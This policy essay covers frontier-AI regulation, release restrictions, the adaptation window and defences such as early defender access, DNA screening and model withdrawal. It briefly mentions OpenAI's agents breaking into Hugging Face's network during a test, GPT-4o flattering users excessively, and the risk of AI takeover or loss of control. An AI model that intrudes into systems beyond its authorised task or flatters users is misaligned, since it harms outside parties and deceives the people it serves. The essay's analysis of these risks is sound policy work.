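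The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore have to pay up to €1.5 billion, even if its model had harmed nobody. A recall is much less useful for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot retrieve copies that others have already downloaded.

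California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies mainly to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. A developer can revise its plan if it publishes its reasons.

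This makes a voluntary safety policy partly enforceable, because a developer breaks the law if it ignores its own plan. But the developer decides what the plan contains, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a hundred-thousandth of the value of the firm in the example.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements. The state's legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025 that prohibited releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law much closer to California's. California's legislature had passed a similar prohibition in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

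The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 deals more directly with audits. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies that signed it agreed to control and monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the work. The accord is voluntary and does not specify a common auditor or testing method.

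Administration officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired by the first deadline may have to work for a month without those standards, and nothing in the accord lets it stop a release.

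### The order on testing before release

In the spring of 2026, people in the AI industry heard that President Trump might require government testing of frontier models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made testing mandatory. A May draft made it voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. Trump postponed the signing hours before it was due because he worried that the order would slow American companies in their competition with China.

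He signed a shorter version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners". The period ends when the first outside partners receive the model, though some news reports said it ran until public release, which comes later. The test covers only cyber security, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

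Section 3(c) rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have required one anyway without authority from an existing law or a new act of Congress.

The government nevertheless influenced two releases within weeks. It barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Officials had not yet finished the framework that the order called for, so both decisions depended on other powers or informal pressure.

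Trump's AI framework was finished in early August but not published. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework does not restrict open models once they are released.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary only in name. That may be how companies experience it, but a secret framework is a poor way to control releases. Developers with access may know what it requires, but nobody else can judge whether the conditions are suitable or whether officials apply them consistently. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the treatment of Fable 5 arbitrary but agrees that the government should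 be able to block unsafe releases.

The laws and agreements compare as follows:

| Measure | Can it block a release? | Safety plan | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks | The Commission can order an evaluation |
| California's SB 53 | No | Developers must publish a plan and follow it | Not required |
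| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | Developers must publish a plan and follow it | Not required |
| Executive Order 14409 | Not formally | Not required | Voluntary testing by the government |
| White House accord | No | Companies promise internal controls | Companies promise to hire an auditor |

### Bills that would go further

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). OpenAI had called in June for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release, a rule that would also favour large, well-funded companies, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

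The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on audits and incident reporting, would have prevented states from adding certain duties of their own. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes.

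Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a powerful AI system. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Neither of the two state laws grants a power this strong, but the department could use it only after a serious incident.

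The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, and it covers only systems that a company already offers to others. The Hugging Face attack prompted the bill, which its sponsors introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The bill would probably not have covered that attack, because the attack began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

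## What are the limits of restricting release, and what else reduces the harm?

Most laws and agreements on frontier models apply to developers. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the main defence belongs elsewhere. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, sets out this view and compares AI with electricity and the internet. In 2026 the institute published their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action.

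### The case against relying on a gate

Restricting release works only while every dangerous model stays restricted. If somebody steals a model or a rival publishes an equally capable one, the restriction fails completely. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI requires no similarly scarce material, and many organisations already know how to build capable models.

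Training a model to refuse harmful requests has a different weakness. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a criminal, and the model usually cannot tell which. A developer therefore cannot block every attacker without also turning away honest users.

Kapoor and Narayanan also object that release restrictions are unfair because they burden companies and users who have harmed nobody, on account of a danger that experts dispute. In their 2026 essay, they say a measure needs a stronger justification if it takes effect before there is evidence of harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking.

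Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions to grow. A government that controls only closed models will find that attackers can use open-weight ones. It may then restrict those too, require approval for each new model, and eventually limit where researchers can work. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where the restrictions should stop.

A rough calculation shows why restricting release has been called brittle. Suppose restricting a model's release stops 90 percent of attackers, while three later barriers each stop half of the attackers who reach them. The restriction alone lets 10 percent through, and the three barriers alone let 12.5 percent through. Together they let 1.25 percent through, assuming they fail independently. If an equally capable open-weight model appears, the restriction stops nobody, but the later barriers still let only 12.5 percent through.

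This is a strong argument against relying only on restricting release, but it also shows that restrictions are worth having while they last. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, since they regard testing before release as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. Their fairness objection is also a matter of degree. They support screening orders for synthetic DNA, which inconveniences honest biologists because of what someone else might do.

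### Encryption and automated bug-finding

Kapoor and Narayanan use two historical comparisons, one of them encryption, to argue that society can manage without extraordinary restrictions. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a way for officials to read private communications, and investigated a programmer who released an encryption program. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

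The comparison with encryption works well for enforcement once software is public, because nobody can recall an encryption program or an open-weight model. It is weaker for closed models, which a company can keep on guarded servers. The possible harms also differ. Encryption mainly protects its users, and although it helps criminals hide, it does not directly help one person kill thousands.

The second comparison is with automated tools for finding software flaws. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. For years, these tools have been better than people at finding some kinds of bugs, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained a great deal because they had better access to their own systems and paid for much of the tools' development.

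But a fuzzer does only part of an attacker's work, because somebody usually still has to work out whether a crash is dangerous and how to exploit it. Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, completed a simulated 32-step attack. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that language models are a real improvement, and that the early internet was not a smooth transition either, since for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. People could repair that damage, as they did after the worms. Neither comparison involves a harm whose first occurrence would be catastrophic, so they cannot settle how to govern one.

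### Does resilience require a survivable first event?

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest mainly in resilience. But a society can adapt after a disaster only if it survives in good enough condition, which is why Wildavsky made an exception for dangers from which people could not recover.

The answer in *AI as Normal Technology* depends on a broad definition of resilience. A "shock" can be the release or theft of a dangerous model, before anyone uses it to cause harm, so resilience includes making harm less likely after the shock as well as limiting the damage. For example, governments can make the materials and equipment for a biological weapon harder to obtain, which would also hinder attackers who never use AI.

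This answers much of the objection, but many of these measures count as anticipation under Wildavsky's definition. A company that refuses a dangerous DNA order prevents the attack before it happens, just as a pre-release gate might. The two sides disagree more about where to put the barriers than about whether to prevent the first case.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides adaptation into avoiding a harmful use of AI, defending against it, and remedying its effects. It recommends adaptation as a complement to restricting what models can do. Avoidance and defence can help prevent a first catastrophe. Remedies can reduce the damage, but relying mainly on them would mean accepting the first disaster.

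The answer is weaker for cyber attacks, which need few or no physical materials, and weaker still for an AI system that people can no longer control. Kapoor and Narayanan think better cyber security and protected infrastructure would help against such a system too, and call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because the true risk might be zero. That uncertainty is a reason to study the risk, but it doesn't show that defences designed for human attackers would be enough.

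Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that resilience is hard to achieve in practice. It requires legislators, agencies, companies and local institutions to work together, and the US federal government has done little of this so far. A president can put pressure on a few AI companies much faster than Congress can improve the security of thousands of hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather improve ordinary policymaking than rely on that pressure, but a government that doesn't build resilience will have little protection when the restriction fails.

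### How much time does a restriction buy?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, offers a way to combine the two approaches in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that governments can't keep a dangerous capability away from everyone indefinitely, so they should build defences during the "adaptation buffer", the time between the capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

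Her argument depends on the difference between the most capable models and any fixed level of capability. Training the best model of the day gets more expensive each year, so a government may be able to watch the few companies that can afford it. But once somebody has reached a given level, matching it gets cheaper quickly. If reaching a dangerous ability costs $1 billion now and the cost falls by two thirds each year, it will cost about $1.4 million after six years. A government trying to restrict that ability would have to watch more and more people.

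Researchers have estimated the window by asking how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

| Source | What it compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

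GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, which lagged by about 5 months on the short tasks. The October estimate of the lag in *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, is longer, but it is based on different tests, so it is not evidence that the gap widened after July.

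These estimates compare the release dates of models with similar scores, so the window for a particular ability could be longer or shorter. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found in July that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was still well behind the most recent closed models. But Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make a model that is already public much more capable. An ability may also become much cheaper when it spreads. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

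A window of four to seven months is long enough to fix a software flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that developers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the update. Together these steps take about two months. But if a volunteer developer receives ten serious reports and spends two weeks on each, the last fix won't be ready for twenty weeks, which is already longer than the shorter estimates of the window.

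Vaccines take longer. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine for emergency use on 2 December 2020, 326 days after the coronavirus's genetic sequence was published. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut that time to 100 days. Even 100 days would fit into the adaptation window only if scientists already knew which pathogen an attacker would use. Governments can use the window to stockpile masks, arrange manufacturing capacity and agree how to run trials, but a network for detecting new diseases may take years to build.

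Suppose a defence takes eleven months to prepare and the dangerous ability becomes widely available after four. Society is then exposed for seven months. Delaying wide availability by three months shortens the exposure to four months if people are building the defence in the meantime, but otherwise it only postpones the danger.

Toner supports short delays of this kind. She also wants researchers to recognise dangerous abilities earlier, for example through uplift trials, so that governments can prepare sooner. She warns that the window may still be too short if AI improves very quickly or several dangers arrive together. She does not think her argument covers AI takeover, because people have much more experience with the misuse of new tools than with machines more capable than themselves.

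### Giving defenders the model first

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to its Mythos models, is the clearest attempt to use the window. It began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. In October Anthropic merged it into a programme with three levels of access. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the highest level is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet its members.

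OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it planned to use Daybreak to widen access to the model and loosen some of the model's cyber safeguards.

Early access has helped defenders find flaws. CNA reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the partners' figures came from only 33 organisations, and that developers had released more than 9,300 patches, equal to about 7 percent of the number of flaws found.

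Finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. Companies that control their own code can do this quickly. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security flaws in April, about as many as in the previous fourteen months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Volunteers who maintain open-source software have had more trouble, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its bug reports because they needed more time to write patches.

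The public record of Anthropic's own scanning looks much worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in November. Anthropic had marked 217 of them, or 0.6 percent, as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck sells security information, but it based this analysis on Anthropic's published records.

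The 0.6 percent figure probably understates the progress. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), its records now give the date when each flaw was "discovered or logged", so the total may include findings that no maintainer has yet received. In May, the dashboard quoted by Openwall (2026) listed 97 patches for 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to maintainers, or about 6 percent. Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But not every finding is useful. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

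Outsiders can't fully check the programme's success. The security expert Bruce Schneier called this a serious problem. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them, but it could let independent auditors examine the records privately.

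The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports Mozilla's optimistic argument for early access. When only skilled people can find certain flaws, an attacker can spend months looking for one while defenders have to protect everything. If AI makes all flaws easy to find, defenders can remove them before an attacker can use them.

Defenders have to fix nearly all of a program's serious flaws, though. Suppose they have fixed 90 percent, and an attacker finds ten of the original flaws at random. The chance that defenders had already fixed all ten is 35 percent (0.9^10). If they have fixed 99 percent, the chance is 90 percent. Defenders' real odds may be better, because attackers and defenders using similar models would probably find many of the same flaws.

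Wider access also creates risk. If each of 200 organisations had a 0.5 percent chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, there would be about a 63 percent chance each year that at least one did. The developer could close the account once it noticed, because the model would still be on its servers. A narrower programme reduces this risk but leaves out more of the schools, hospitals and small agencies that need help.

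### Updating software before attackers use the fix

Patching a flaw protects every machine that installs the update against attacks that use it, whether the attacker is a person or an AI system. But attackers can learn from a published fix that the older version is vulnerable. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

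Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix because some people update slowly (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). Epoch's result suggests that this protects users less than before, since attackers may be able to learn enough from the fix itself.

Developers can respond by delivering fixes sooner after writing them and installing updates automatically. Anthropic recommends shorter update cycles and protections that work even without a particular patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. It also found that businesses using its tools had patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

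Developers who rush out an update have less time to catch faults like the one in CrowdStrike's 2024 update. A hospital may reasonably wait until it knows an update will not disable its equipment. Developers can reduce this risk by sending an update to a small share of users first, but the remaining users stay exposed for longer.

### Screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early

Companies that make DNA can check who their customers are as well as what they order. These checks apply to a physical step that an attacker might need regardless of which AI model they used. The best evidence is still the 2025 study that found and largely fixed a weakness in the screening software.

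Screening DNA orders works poorly against a determined attacker if some companies don't do it. Members of an industry consortium that says it covers about 80 percent of the market have agreed to screen. If they caught 97 percent of dangerous orders, screening would stop about 78 percent of those sent to a company chosen at random. But an attacker would look for a company that didn't screen. Desktop machines that make DNA create a similar gap unless their manufacturers build in checks. A rule covering every supplier would therefore help much more than slightly better software that only some suppliers use.

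Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. Governments could then learn from harmless failures, though the experts would have to keep their findings from attackers.

If prevention fails, early detection can still make an epidemic much smaller. Laboratories can test wastewater or samples from patients and travellers for signs of a new disease. If infections double every three days, detecting the disease two weeks earlier allows a response when there are about one twenty-fifth as many infections (2^(14/3) ≈ 25).

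An attack in many places at once would be harder to contain but easier to detect. Suppose monitoring has a 30 percent chance of detecting an outbreak in one city during its first two weeks. If outbreaks begin in twenty cities and the chances are independent, the probability of detecting at least one in that time is more than 99.9 percent. Detection would warn the other cities, provided officials shared the result and believed it.

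This approach is limited because many tests look only for known pathogens. Broader genetic sequencing can find unfamiliar ones, but it costs more and may miss them while they are rare. A disease that causes no symptoms for a long time could also spread widely before doctors see a pattern. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. Even prompt detection saves few lives if officials wait for certainty before acting or have no protective equipment to distribute.

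### Taking a model back

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model flatter users excessively. A developer can prepare by deciding what evidence would justify a withdrawal, who can order one at night or over a weekend, and which older model customers can use instead.

Withdrawing a model could itself cause harm if its users have no substitute. If hospitals or security teams depended on the model, switching it off during an attack might disable part of the defence. Developers could practise withdrawals by moving a few customers to an older model and checking what stops working.

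Withdrawing a model depends on somebody noticing the danger, and it can't remove information a user has already obtained. Developers can't withdraw open-weight models, though AISI counts this as a benefit for users who want a model that its developer can't change or discontinue.

### Which measures help if the first case is large?

The answer depends on how early each measure acts:

| Measure | When it can act | Effect on a large first case |
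|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders | Before the attack | Can prevent it if users install the fixes in time |
| Screening of DNA orders | Before the attack | Can prevent it if the attacker needs a supplier that checks |
| Faster patching | Before and during the attack | Can prevent it or slow its spread, but cannot undo damage |
| Early detection of outbreaks | After release, before most infections | Can make it smaller |
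| Withdrawal of a model | After somebody notices a danger | Can prevent the attack only if warning signs come first |

A government worried that the first attack could be catastrophic should prioritize measures that work before an attack or early in one. Withdrawing a model is still useful against a second attack, or when the model misbehaves in small ways before large ones.

### When only some developers hold back

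How much one company's restraint helps depends on the harm. With accidents, each careful developer makes everyone safer even if the others do nothing. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of losing control of a model and causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 9.6 percent. It falls to 7.8 percent if one developer eliminates its own risk, and to 2 percent if four do.

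Misuse is different because an attacker can choose the least careful developer's model. If that model is equally capable, the other four developers' precautions only delay the attack.

When a leading developer holds back a model, defenders gain at most the time it takes a capable but less careful rival to catch up. If the developer waits six months and the rival is two months behind, defenders get two extra months. For the remaining four, the developer's customers go without the model's benefits while attackers can get an equivalent one elsewhere. The delay would give defenders more time if the rival had been learning from the leader's public model, because withholding it would slow the rival's progress.

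In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan see no straightforward reason for countries to compete by allowing careless use of AI, because most accidents harm people locally. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not to build unsafe nuclear power stations. Their argument is plausible for a faulty medical system in a hospital, but less convincing for agents that can break into a stranger's network, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. It doesn't apply to an attacker who uses a foreign model to start an epidemic.

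National rules also have limited power over foreign open-weight models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI could measure the model's cyber skills, but neither the British nor the American government could require the company to keep the weights private.

Governments disagree partly because open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both claims can be true, because a model that is very useful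 to a skilled security team can still endanger organisations without one.

Countries that compete over AI may still agree on narrower rules. In essays published by Brookings, American and Chinese members of a joint dialogue discussed whether their governments could coordinate against misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups. Neither government would benefit if a terrorist started an epidemic, so they have more reason to agree on screening DNA orders than on limiting their own military uses of AI. They might also agree to ban open-weight releases of models that test above a set level of biological or cyber capability. Anyone could check a published model against that limit, but only after its weights were public.
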